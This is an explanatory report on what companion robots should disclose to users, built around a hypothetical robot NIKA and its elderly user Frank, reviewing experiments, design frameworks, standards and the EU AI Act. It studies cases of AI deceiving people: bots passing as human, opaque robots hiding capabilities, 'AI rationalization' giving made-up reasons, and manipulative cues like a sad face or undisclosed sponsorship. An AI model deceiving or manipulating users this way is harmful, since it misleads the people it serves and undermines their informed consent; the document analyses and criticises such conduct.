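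People cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with humans (41%). But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. This difference wasn't significant in the first round, but it was in the second and third, and the gap persisted through all 50 rounds. Bots that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than real humans did, but they lost this advantage when people knew they were bots. Participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so the loss mattered to them too.

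Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then tried to avoid the loss of efficiency without deceiving anyone. They told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but that people seemed to do better if they treated it like a human. This made essentially no difference. A single sentence before the game is a fairly weak remedy, though, so the result doesn't rule out better ones.

Later experiments partly support the finding. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated roughly six percentage points more with partners described as human than with those described as either rule-based programs or large language models. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) reports that people trusted and cooperated less across several economic games when they knew an AI was making their partner's decisions. When they didn't know whether their partner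 was a human or an AI, their expected payoffs were no different from those of people who knew they were playing with humans.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) is an exception. Its participants received only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, and the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation better than the label "human" or "AI" did. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated and expected cooperation in return in nearly half of the choices in both conditions, and did so slightly more often with AI. Perhaps the label matters less when people can't tell the machine's behaviour from everyone else's. Whatever the reason, designers can't assume that disclosure will reduce cooperation by the same amount in every setting.

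These results are even harder to apply to Frank. The bots disclosed only that they were not human, which Frank already knows about NIKA. The experiments don't show what would happen if a robot disclosed its goal or its assumptions about the user. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limit their result to one form of transparency and one form of efficiency.

### When hiding an ability is the best strategy

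A robot can also hide its abilities from someone who knows it is a robot. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) use game theory in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* to work out when this helps. In their main example, a person and a robot arm build a tower from blocks. Both receive the same points and know how to earn them, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

However, the person doesn't know the robot's type. A "capable" robot can pick up any block, while a "confused" one can pick up only the smaller blocks nearby. She starts with a belief, which is a probability for each type, and updates it after every move she sees:

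new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × probability that this type would make the observed move

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and she rescales the results to add up to 1. If the robot reaches for a large, distant block, she becomes more confident that it is capable. A transparent robot chooses some moves because they reveal its type. An opaque robot behaves so that she ends up with the same belief whichever type it is.

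To find the best behaviour, the algorithm looks ahead to the end of the task. It assigns a value V to each combination of the state of the task, s, and the person's belief, b:

V(s, b) = r(s) + the maximum of [b(capable) × V(next, if capable) + b(confused) × V(next, if confused)]

Here r(s) is the immediate reward, and "next" is the state and belief that follow from the players' actions. The maximum is over all combinations of one action for the person and one for each type of robot. The person must choose a single action because she doesn't know which type she has, but each type can act differently. The best combination is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can expect to do better by changing only their own action, given what they know. In some equilibria both types make the same moves, which makes the robot opaque even though nobody programmed it to hide anything.

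### An example with numbers

Sagheb and colleagues illustrate this with a line that runs from 0 to 2. Finishing at 0, where the nearer block is, earns 1 point, finishing at 2 earns 2, and finishing anywhere else earns nothing. The person and the robot start together at 0.6 and have five moves. Each time, the person can shift their joint position by 0.2 in either direction or leave it alone, and the robot shifts it by 0.1. A capable robot can push left or right, but a confused one can only push left. The person thinks there is a 20% chance that the robot is capable. The researchers find that both types of robot should always push left, toward the nearer block.

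The payoffs below are an illustration that uses their numbers but adds assumptions about how quickly the person learns.

| Strategy | Points if capable (20%) | Points if confused (80%) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone heads left | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The person heads right regardless, and a capable robot helps | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A capable robot signals by moving right, and the person understands after one move | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
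| A capable robot signals by moving right, and the person needs four moves to be convinced | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

If everyone heads left, they cover 0.3 per move and reach the nearer block in two moves. If the person heads right regardless, a confused robot pulls against her, and they finish at 1.1, between the blocks.

A quick learner can do better than either. She steps right on the first move and watches the robot. If it also moves right, they are at 0.9 and can reach the distant block in the four remaining moves. If it moves left, they are at 0.7 and still have time to turn back. Transparency is therefore the best strategy for her.

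Now suppose that her belief rises by only 10 percentage points each time the robot moves right. Since the distant block is worth twice as much, she should aim for it only if she thinks the robot is more than 50% likely to be capable. Until then she moves left while the robot moves right, and after four moves they have drifted to 0.2. She is now convinced, at 60%, but they have only one move left. They can still get 1 point if they both turn back, but they get nothing if she acts on her new belief. Signaling has gained them nothing, so the robot might as well have headed left from the start.

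Short interactions have a similar effect. With only four moves, even a capable robot and a person who trusted it completely could get no further than 1.8, so knowing its type would be useless. In the simulations by Sagheb and colleagues, opacity was optimal from more starting positions when the task was shorter or the person learned more slowly. It was also optimal more often when the simulated person forgot everything except the robot's latest move. Signalling takes moves away from the task, and it helps only if the person understands the signal in time to use it.

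The simulated person in the example takes each move to the left as evidence that the robot is confused, so she becomes certain that it is, even when it is capable. If she had known that both types would move left, she would have learned nothing from the moves and her estimate would have stayed at 20%. Sagheb and colleagues describe opaque robots as withholding information, but a capable robot here leads her to believe that it lacks a capacity it has. That is close to Danaher's hidden state deception, although the purpose is to earn her more points.

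Applying the model could also lead to bad advice about people like Frank. Because he is forgetful, the advice would tend to be opacity, and a policy of telling less to those who learn slowly would hide the most from the people least able to find things out for themselves. This advice follows from the assumption that the robot can communicate only through its moves, which is reasonable for studying motion but not for designing a companion. NIKA can talk, so it could say "I can't lift anything heavier than a book" before starting a task and repeat it whenever Frank forgot. The model shows only when it is inefficient for a robot to disclose something through its moves.

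### Trying opaque robots on people

Sagheb and colleagues tested the idea on 43 people in two experiments. In both, the transparent robot was programmed to receive a bonus for actions that revealed its type, while the opaque robot followed the model's optimal policy.

Thirty people took part online, sharing control of a simulated car with a robot in three tasks (passing, turning and parking), each lasting only three moves. They scored significantly higher with the opaque robot overall, and also in passing and turning individually. They didn't clearly prefer either robot.

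The other 13 participants, whose average age was about 24, built towers with a real robot arm. Each person built eight towers of six blocks and could earn a small bonus for high scores. Participants correctly identified the transparent robot's type 75% of the time and the opaque robot's type 48% of the time, which was about chance. But they scored higher with the opaque robot, and again had no clear preference between the two.

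The scoring probably helped the opaque robot. The pair gained half a point for choosing the same block and lost half a point for choosing different ones, but a taller block added only a tenth of a point. A robot that picks the same block whatever its own type is easy to match, and Sagheb and colleagues suggest this consistency helped people coordinate. The statistical tests also treated repeated trials by the same person as independent observations, which can make results look more certain than they are.

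The experiments are still decent evidence that people can perform better with a robot they understand less well. They also show why task performance and control need separate measures, since participants who misjudged the robot's type could still score well but would have had a poor basis for deciding what else to use it for.

### Robots that announce what they will do

Some of the evidence for disclosure comes from a 2018 study by Kerstin Fischer and her colleagues. The medical robot they studied described its current and upcoming actions, with remarks such as "I am going to come closer now". Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, report that these announcements improved participants' comfort and trust.

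In later work on the same robot, Fischer argued that revealing a robot's real capabilities and processing could hinder the interaction. She suggested that human conversation runs smoothly because people leave so much unsaid. This is compatible with the earlier result. A patient who hears that the robot is about to come closer can brace herself or ask it to wait, but she can't act on an explanation of how it detects her arm, which might only remind her how little the robot understands. Fischer's objection therefore applies much more strongly to explaining NIKA's sensor fusion than to explaining why it has just rolled up to Frank's chair.

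How a robot communicates may also affect trust. *On the importance of patient acceptance for medical robotic imaging* describes an experiment with a robot that performs ultrasound scans of the neck. The robot's speech affected patients' trust more than its gestures did. The researchers also monitored heart rate as a sign of stress, which is useful because a patient may say she trusts a machine while her pulse suggests she isn't comfortable with it.

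Trust and comfort do not show whether people decide well. *Transparency in HRI* (2021) comes closer to measuring control. In its scenario, a robot assessed suspected Covid-19 patients arriving at a hospital. People made better-informed decisions about their health when the interaction was more transparent. The effect of the robot's errors on trust depended on the level of transparency. If disclosure reduces trust in a robot that makes mistakes, this may be a benefit, because people will be more likely to check its advice.

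People also want a robot to say more when something has gone wrong. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants found communication less of an effort when the robot responded correctly or acted without spelling out what it had understood. When it had misinterpreted them, they felt that explicit confirmation was necessary. The study also identifies the severity of the consequences as a reason to put more effort into communicating. NIKA could therefore fetch a newspaper without comment but should read back the name of a pill. Felzmann and colleagues cite research that similarly suggests robots should explain themselves in critical situations and that explanations may be less useful during normal operation.

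### A robot that displays what it hears

Rudaz and Licoppe studied what happens when a robot always discloses the same kind of information. They used Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. By default, the tablet shows an automatic transcript of what the user said for three seconds. At a science museum in Paris in 2022, the researchers recorded visitors chatting with the robot, some with this transcript and some with a blank tablet. They analysed where 44 of the visitors looked during the three seconds after each of their first 20 remarks.

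With the transcript, visitors spent an average of 27 seconds of this time looking at the transcript area of the tablet and 18 seconds looking at the robot's head and body. With the blank tablet, they spent an average of 6 seconds looking at the same area and 38 seconds looking at the robot. The transcript drew attention away from the face and gestures that were supposed to make the robot easy to talk to.

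The transcript also changed what people thought the robot was doing. In one recording, a visitor asks to shake Pepper's hand, but the software registers a request to close its hand. The robot moves its arms, and she reaches out, thinking it is offering a slightly clumsy handshake. Her companion, who has been watching the tablet, tells her that the robot understood "close the hand". In another recording, a visitor asks Pepper to look up and it refuses. Her companion points out that it has mistaken the French word *lever* for *laver*, "to wash", and she repeats her question more clearly. Visitors referred to the transcript in 23 of the 54 recorded conversations that had one. In nine of them, somebody used it to reinterpret something the robot had done.

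Rudaz and Licoppe advise designers not to show such transcripts constantly. In a casual chat, people usually carry on as long as the replies make sense, and a transcript draws attention to mistakes that might not have mattered. They suggest showing it only when the software is unsure of what it heard, or after details such as names and dates, which people also tend to repeat back to each other. They closely analyze two short recordings and leave open whether transcripts do more to disrupt conversation than to prevent serious misunderstandings.

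The recordings could also support the opposite conclusion. Without the transcript, the visitor who wanted Pepper to look up might have left thinking that it had refused her request, when it had refused to wash something. The transcript made the conversation less smooth, but it let her see what had gone wrong and try again. The handshake is a better example of a harmless illusion, since she lost very little by believing in it for a few seconds. If NIKA misheard Frank's answer to a question about his medication, he would need to know about the mistake, even if showing it to him interrupted the conversation.

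Other disclosures can also have mixed effects. Rudaz and Licoppe describe an experiment in which Pepper's tablet displayed the robot's goals, its current actions and its picture of its surroundings. Several results were better with the display, but people rated the robot's communication skills higher without it. A company that measured only communication skills would have removed the display.

### What a better score can justify

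A higher score doesn't settle whether a robot manipulates people, because the main accounts of manipulation are about how an influence works, not how much it achieves. If success ruled out manipulation, only unsuccessful tactics could be manipulative. NIKA's sad face might double the number of quizzes Frank completes, but it would still put the same pressure on him.

The score may also measure the wrong thing. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated less tended to earn less, so a fall in cooperation plausibly hurt them. When Frank turns down an invitation, the company's acceptance rate falls, but he may benefit from a free afternoon. If NIKA tells him about the mood log and he then accepts fewer quizzes, the company could count the drop against transparency, although it may show that he now has more control. To tell the difference, the company would have to measure progress towards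 a goal Frank has set himself and ask him whether he stands by his refusals.

The model of opaque robots avoids this problem by assuming that both partners share a reward and know what it is. In Frank's case, that assumption is often in dispute. The sponsor's sales target isn't his goal, and once he has refused a quiz, the designers can't assume that another quiz counts as a success for him too.

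Efficiency is a good reason for opacity when the assumption holds and the hidden information wouldn't change what the person wants to do. If Frank stumbles, NIKA should steady him without first explaining which arm is stronger. If they are carrying a table together, it should move predictably rather than demonstrate its range of motion. In both cases Frank knows and shares the goal, he is the one a delay would harm, and he can ask questions afterwards. The same reasoning supports not mentioning sensor fusion, but it doesn't support hiding the mood log, which NIKA has plenty of time to mention.

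Even a real gain in efficiency must be weighed against other reasons for disclosure. Felzmann and colleagues base the ethical case for transparency on autonomy and informed consent, which don't depend on whether transparency makes people like or trust a robot more. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the prisoner's dilemma experiment in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped that people would have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

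Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also think that the people who interact with machines must decide whether efficiency is worth the deception. They point out that a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand, much as orchestras have agreed to audition musicians behind a screen. NIKA's designers rarely face this difficulty. In the first week, the robot can ask Frank whether he wants to hear its reasons every time, only when something unusual happens, or only when he asks, without losing any benefit he would want to keep.

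## Choosing what to disclose: goals, premises and reasoning

Even if Frank tells NIKA he wants to hear its reasons only when he asks, its designers still have to decide what the answer will contain. NIKA could truthfully explain a single quiz invitation by citing a sensor reading, an entry in his profile, a rule its software wrote last month, or the company's reason for putting quizzes in the robot. Frank won't want to hear all of this every afternoon, and a company that can choose freely will be tempted to give whichever explanation gets people to accept the invitation.

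### The revised usability principles

Fronemann and colleagues revise five of the six usability principles that encouraged designers to hide things.

| Principle | What the revised version asks for | In Frank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Tell users, within reasonable limits, what the robot is doing, which data it uses, which conclusions it has drawn and how to change them | NIKA mentions that it has him down as someone who dislikes mornings, and how to correct this |
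| Low cognitive load | Help users understand what happens to their data, in small pieces that suit the moment, and remind them later of what they chose | NIKA explains the microphone when it first needs it |
| Error prevention | Count privacy mistakes as errors too | He finds out that the camera is on before he gets changed |
| Consistency | Use standard signals for sensors and behaviours, so that people need fewer explanations over time | The same light always means that NIKA is listening |
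| Efficiency of use | Break the terms and conditions into units that people can understand, and make users aware of "certain interaction goals and premises" | He learns that the robot is trying to get him to train his memory |

The principle of low cognitive load changes the most. Originally, designers were supposed to leave out whatever the user didn't need for the task. Fronemann and colleagues argue that leaving things out can add to the load, because Frank then has to work out from general terms and conditions what he is agreeing to. They conclude that designers should not use low cognitive load or efficiency as an excuse to hide as many of NIKA's decisions as possible.

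This is convincing for the set-up, where Frank has something to work out, but less so for the afternoon invitations, since not hearing about the mood log takes him no effort. The revised principle of error prevention gives a better reason to tell him about the log, which is that he may be the only person who can notice when it is wrong.

The list includes no revised version of the simple conceptual model, the principle that came with the advice to hide algorithmic inference. Fronemann and colleagues instead recommend that the robot introduce each sensor and its function, so that users gradually form an accurate picture of the robot. Frank would then learn what NIKA can see and hear, but not what its software concludes about him. Where the old advice conflicts with the revised feedback principle, designers should follow the feedback principle, which explicitly covers automatic conclusions.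 Fronemann and colleagues have not tested the revisions with users, and they call for long-term studies.

### An inventory for one behaviour

The word "certain" leaves designers to decide which goals and premises to mention. They will find this easier if they list the robot's goals and premises before writing any explanations. The list should cover one behaviour at a time, because a claim about the whole robot, such as "NIKA supports your wellbeing", is too vague for Frank to dispute.

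1. List every goal that the behaviour serves and whose goal it is. Include whatever the software's training rewards, even if nobody in the company would call it a goal.
2. List the premises about the user. Keep apart what the sensors recorded, what the software inferred and what somebody simply assumed.
3. Write down the rule that leads from the goals and premises to the action, in a sentence that the engineers would accept as accurate.
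4. List what the user can change, and what the robot will still do for him if he changes it.

For an invitation at three o'clock, the result might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep Frank mentally active | The designers, and Frank too if he has said he wants this |
| Goal | Get as many accepted invitations as possible | The operator, which chose this measure for training |
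| Goal (sponsor case only) | Sell puzzle subscriptions | The sponsor |
| Data | Times of past invitations, his answers, his activity level | The sensors and the log |
| Inference | He is rarely in the mood for a quiz before noon | The software |
| Assumption | Brain training would do him good | Whoever filled in this part of the profile |
| Rule | Invite him at the time when he is most likely to accept | The software |
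| What he can change | The times, the games, the log, or whether NIKA invites him at all | Frank |

The goals are probably the hardest part to complete honestly. A company may sincerely believe that NIKA's purpose is wellbeing, but if training rewards accepted invitations, the robot will try to get invitations accepted. Assumptions are easy to overlook because they are recorded alongside facts. "Brain training would do him good" appears in the profile beside his age, and after a while nobody remembers that it was a guess.

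Listing what Frank can change also shows whether he has a real choice. If the only alternative to the mood log is to return the robot, telling him about the log gives him very little control. Fronemann and colleagues recommend graded options that would let him switch off the cameras or microphones and still use NIKA in a more limited way. The same approach would let him delete the log and accept worse timing.

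### What to say unprompted, on request, or to others

The robot should volunteer information that might change the user's decision if the user has no particular reason to ask for it. Frank, for example, would not think to ask whether a puzzle company pays for his quizzes. The robot should also volunteer any new use of old data and any goal that serves someone other than the user.

Designers can also examine why they are reluctant to disclose something. If they want to leave it out because they expect that telling users would lead to more refusals, they already believe it matters to the users' decision, and the robot should bring it up. The same motive made Anna's silence manipulative in Breakey's example about the abortion debate.

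Most other facts about the user can wait until he asks. NIKA doesn't need to recite its notes on Frank's moods, but Frank can ask about them only if he knows they exist. The robot should therefore tell him that it keeps a log and roughly what the log is for, and let him decide how much of it to see. It also shouldn't read entries aloud while a neighbour is visiting.

Engineers and inspectors need a much longer list, including how the robot combines sensor readings, how often its inferences are wrong, what its training rewarded and how the rules have changed since delivery. Frank could do little with most of this himself, but he benefits if somebody competent checks it. Telling inspectors about an item does not excuse the company from telling Frank, and the sales target should appear on both lists.

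Carers are a more delicate case because they often want information that belongs to the user. Rachel needs to know that NIKA cannot lift her father if he falls, but not how many quizzes he refused in October, unless he has agreed to share that. Visitors haven't agreed to anything, so they should at least learn that the robot is recording. Fronemann and colleagues leave such situations to future research, including who may see the data when several people live with one robot.

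By these standards, the designers should disclose sensor fusion mainly to inspectors and have a one-sentence explanation ready in case Frank asks. NIKA should tell Frank that the mood log exists and show him its contents on request. The designers should remove the sad face rather than disclose it, because explaining it would not stop it from pressuring Frank.

### The quiz invitation, rewritten

In their revision of the scene, Fronemann and colleagues want NIKA to show its reasoning from the profile and tell Frank how to adjust it. They would introduce these functions during set-up to prevent misunderstandings later. The script below follows their advice and adds the goal, the rule and an explicit option to refuse.

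| Moment | NIKA's words | What Frank learns |
|---|---|---|
| The invitation | "In March you asked me to suggest a quiz every day, to keep your mind active. Would you like one now? It's fine to say no." | The goal, whose it is, and that he can refuse |
| He asks why it has come now | "I keep notes on when you say yes and no. You usually say no before lunch, so I ask in the afternoon. You can see the notes, correct them or tell me to stop keeping them." | The premise, the rule and what he can change |
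| He declines | "All right. I'll ask again tomorrow." | That refusing has no further consequences |
| He has declined for a week | "You've said no every day this week. Do you still want me to suggest quizzes?" | That he can change the goal itself |
| The sponsor case | "A company pays for me to offer you this puzzle, and it sells a subscription. I also have puzzles that nobody pays for." | Whose other goal is involved, and an alternative |

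The script works only if its lines are true. The original profile doesn't record any request from Frank, so NIKA can't truthfully say "you asked me" based on it. An honest version would be something like "Your profile lists brain training as good for you, but I don't know whether you want it." This is clumsy because nobody asked Frank what he wanted during the set-up, so the best way for a designer to improve the line is to ask him.

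The invitation also gives Frank's reason for wanting the quizzes without promising that they will protect his memory, which would be a riskier claim.

Frank would soon get tired of hearing the full invitation every day. After a week or two, NIKA could shorten it to "Time for a quiz?" and give the explanation only when he asks. This fits the revised principle of consistency as long as the inventory stays the same. If the software starts using a different rule or the operator adds a goal, Frank's earlier understanding is out of date and NIKA should explain itself again.

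### Three frameworks for content

Researchers have proposed more general lists of what a robot should disclose. In *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes several "models" that people need. Four cover the robot's purpose (the intentional model), what it is doing and can do (the task model), how it makes decisions (the analytical model) and what it knows about its surroundings (the environment model). Two others concern the human partner, covering who is responsible for what (the teamwork model) and what the robot has inferred about the person, such as whether she is tired or stressed (the human state model).

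*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014), by Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes three levels of information a system can show its operators. It builds on the idea that operators need to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Level 1 covers the system's goals, current actions and plans; level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account; and level 3 covers what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. In a later experiment by Joseph Mercado, Chen and others, people used a system that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles. The more of this information the system showed them, the better they judged when to accept its advice, and they did not report a higher workload.

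In *How People Explain Action* (2017), Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle say they think robots should explain themselves in terms similar to those people use for each other's behaviour, because people will apply the same framework to any machine that seems to act intentionally. We usually explain an intentional act by the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires on which she acted. "She took an umbrella because she thought it would rain" mentions a belief, and "because she wanted to stay dry" mentions a desire. Sometimes we instead explain where those reasons came from, for example by saying that her mother always nagged her about the weather.

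| Framework | An explanation of the quiz invitation | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lyons | NIKA's purpose is to keep Frank active, and its software has inferred that he feels better in the afternoon | A sales target, if the company states only the robot's official purpose |
| Jessie Chen and colleagues | NIKA wants to start a quiz, has compared possible times, and expects him to accept with a probability of 70% | Whether Frank shares the goal |
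| De Graaf and Malle | NIKA wants Frank to stay active and believes that he prefers afternoons | Who gave NIKA this goal, unless the explanation includes the history of its reasons |

Lyons's framework is the best of the three for the mood log because it explicitly includes the robot's model of the person. The three levels are useful for checking whether an explanation is complete, and they add a forecast with its uncertainty, which the script lacks. Knowing that NIKA predicts a "yes" might help Frank notice that the robot has come to rely on his habits. But Chen and her colleagues had military operators in mind, who normally know whose interests the system serves, whereas Frank cannot assume that NIKA serves his.

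Beliefs and desires correspond closely to premises and goals, and Frank would find them easiest to understand. The history of reasons is particularly useful in the sponsor case. "I'd like us to try this puzzle" may fairly describe the robot's current goal, but "because a company pays for it" explains where that goal came from. None of the frameworks routinely requires a designer to identify whose goal it is, so the inventory should include an owner for each goal.

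### Explanations that sound like a mind

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2020) sees a danger in "robot mindreading", which means attributing mental states to a robot to explain and predict its behaviour. Designers who encourage it may make a robot easier to get along with but its real decision process harder to see. Conversely, a display of the robot's software architecture may be accurate but makes it difficult to think of the robot as having a humanlike mind.

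Páez's main examples are systems that give humanlike explanations without trying to report how they reached a decision. In one approach, which Upol Ehsan and colleagues call "AI rationalization", the system gives the explanation a person might have given for the same behaviour. They defend this partly by arguing that people often can't tell what caused their own actions and make up plausible reasons on the spot. The explanations are quick and intuitive, and the researchers expected them to increase users' confidence and rapport. Páez replies that the result is, in a sense, a lying robot, because it gives a false account of its decision without a disclaimer.

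Páez also doubts that the benefits are as well established as designers assume. In some brain-imaging studies, humanlike robots activated regions associated with reading others' intentions. Other studies found no such response, or a different one when people believed that their opponent in a game was a machine. A 2011 meta-analysis found that trust in robots depended most on the robots' characteristics, especially how well they performed. It included few studies of human factors, so it doesn't show that a humanlike manner has no effect. Páez was writing in 2020, but his distinction between momentary rapport and trust in a robot's overall performance doesn't depend on those studies.

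Páez's pragmatic answer to the conflict is that how much opacity people should tolerate depends on how useful the humanlike explanation is, to whom, and what could go wrong. A lonely user may benefit from a companion that seems understanding, without wanting to know how it works. Friendly chatter doesn't help a developer trying to fix the same robot, and health professionals will want to know whether it could harm a vulnerable patient. Páez thinks no formula can settle how to weigh usefulness against risk. But he argues that in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and finance, a plausible explanation is not enough, and the reasons given must match the underlying process.

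This works well for some of NIKA's decisions. Frank can live with a vague account of how the robot found him in the kitchen, but if it advises him to skip a pill, he and his doctor need the actual basis for the advice. The approach works less well for the sponsored quiz. A puzzle is low-stakes and "I thought you'd enjoy this one" is pleasant to hear, so the explanation might pass if judged by usefulness and immediate risk, although it conceals the sponsorship, which Frank would most want to know about.

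Part of the problem is who weighs what to disclose. Páez considers both users' needs and the risk aversion of the people responsible for deploying the robot, who may profit from the opacity. Small stakes can also add up when a companion robot influences someone every day for years.

Páez considers whether users are entitled to believe what a robot tells them unless something seems wrong, as people usually are with each other. He rejects this for high-stakes cases, but it protects users poorly in other cases too, because an invented explanation that sounds reasonable gives them no reason to doubt it.

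The conflict is narrower than it first appears, though. Suppose the software comes at three o'clock because Frank has accepted most often at that time. NIKA could explain this in several ways:

- "I missed you."
- "I think you're in a better mood after lunch."
- "You say yes more often after lunch."

Missing him had nothing to do with the decision. The remark about his mood is accurate only if the software estimates his mood and uses it to choose the time. If the software just counts acceptances, the remark makes a sales technique sound like consideration. But a belief attributed to the robot can be a good summary of a variable in its software, so designers can be truthful in ordinary language. Páez himself accepts that the two goals are compatible in principle.

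It therefore seems best to vary the amount of detail in an explanation with the stakes, but always to give the real reason. Designers then need a way to check that the reason is real, since a language model can produce all three sentences equally fluently.

### Principles and standards

The fourth of the Principles of Robotics drawn up for two British research councils, the EPSRC and the AHRC, addresses what a robot should disclose. This is the principle against exploitative deception that Sharkey and Sharkey called a step in the right direction. As quoted by Páez, it also requires a robot's machine nature to be transparent. It allows a robot to give the impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who owns or interacts with the robot can discover its true nature "and perhaps what it was really manufactured to do".

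The principle is not law. It requires only that people can find things out, so a company could comply by answering questions. The word "perhaps" makes it weakest on the robot's purpose, which is what Frank would most need to know in the sponsor case.

IEEE 7001, the finished version of the engineering standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft, is also voluntary. It distinguishes five audiences: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each audience it defines levels from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. For users, they run roughly as follows:

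1. The user gets accessible documentation with examples of how the robot will behave.
2. She gets interactive training material.
3. She can ask the robot why it has just done something.
4. She can ask what it would do in a given situation.
5. The robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanations to her needs.

A designer can set different targets for different audiences, and a higher level is not always better. Level 5 might exhaust Frank, while level 1 would leave him with a manual he may never open. Being able to ask "why?" and "what if?" seems about right for a companion. But the levels mostly describe how people can obtain explanations, so a robot could answer every "why?" and still never mention who benefits. Designers also need the inventory to determine what the explanations should cover.

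### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties fall on different parties and start at different times. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. NIKA's manufacturer is therefore a provider, and a care home that used the robot would be a deployer. Frank is neither when he uses the robot at home, because that use is personal.

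Several dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Provision | What it requires | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and no exploiting of vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025 |
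| Article 13 | High-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use, and come with clear instructions | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law |
| Article 50(1) | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
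| Article 50(3) | People must learn that an emotion-recognition system is operating on them | Deployers | Since 2 August 2026 |

Article 5 looks closest to the question of manipulation, but its threshold is high. The sad face may well be a deceptive technique, and Frank's age could make him vulnerable, but one unwanted quiz is hardly a significant harm. The case would be much stronger if a robot used the same face to get him to spend his savings. According to the Act's preamble, harms can accumulate over time, so daily pressure might eventually meet the threshold too. The bans that the omnibus added on 2 December 2026 concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they don't apply to NIKA's quizzes.

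Article 13 requires more detail than the other provisions. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, known risks, and any information that helps deployers interpret its output. These instructions are for deployers, so a care home would get them, but Frank would not be entitled to them under this article.

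Whether NIKA is a high-risk system depends on how it works. Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and the Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. If NIKA infers Frank's mood from his expression, Article 13 will probably apply from December 2027. If it uses only the times at which he refuses, it does not count as high-risk on this ground, even though the profile it builds may be just as revealing.

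The omnibus also lets a company keep selling a high-risk model without meeting the new requirements if it lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change the design. A version of NIKA that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years.

The omnibus also moved machinery, which includes mobile robots, to a part of the Act under which Article 13 does not apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machine safety. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding rules to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Read literally, the change also removes such AI systems from Articles 5 and 50. It may therefore matter whether the software that talks to Frank counts as a separate system from the software that stops the robot from running into him. Software used only for assistance or convenience does not count as a safety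 component unless its failure would endanger someone.

Article 50 already applies. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, lists humanoid robots and companion devices among the systems that must identify themselves, at the latest when someone first interacts with them. Mishcon de Reya notes that the Commission's guidelines leave limited scope for the exception for obvious cases, so NIKA's maker would be unwise to rely on the robot's appearance. The guidelines are not themselves binding. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they become applicable only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages, but the duties in Article 50 don't depend on their adoption.

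Frank learns almost nothing from the notice, because he already knows that NIKA is a machine. Article 50(1) doesn't require the robot to reveal its goal, its premises or a sponsor. It also doesn't address the opposite mistake, where Frank thinks he is talking to software but a remote employee is operating the robot.

A notice about emotion recognition would be more useful to him, but deployers are the ones who must give it. The company might count as a deployer if it runs NIKA as a continuing service. If it only sold him the robot, there may be no deployer to tell him. Residents of a care home, by contrast, would be entitled to the notice.

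Other EU laws may help Frank more with the mood log and the sponsor. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that holds his log must tell him what it uses the data for and who receives it, and must give him a copy if he asks. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding a practice's commercial intent as misleading when this is likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. The same applies to disclosing that intent too late, so a company that mentioned the sponsor only after Frank had subscribed could still be breaking the law.

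## Choosing how to disclose it: movement, signals, displays and dialogue

Once a company has decided what NIKA should tell Frank, it has to choose how the robot will tell him. The robot can move in a way that shows where it is going, light up a sensor, display information on a screen, or talk. Walker (2025), in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, warns that a poor choice can be worse than none, because a robot that overwhelms people with status information or distracts them with badly timed alerts is a hazard.

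### Movement that shows where the robot is going

People who watch a robot reach across a table start guessing what it will pick up long before it gets there. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish *predictable* motion, which is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. Similarly, people keep a diary in their usual scrawl but write more carefully in a note for someone else.

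Predictability and legibility conflict when possible goals are close together. A straight reach for the right-hand object is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the left-hand one. To be legible, the robot has to swing its hand out to the right.

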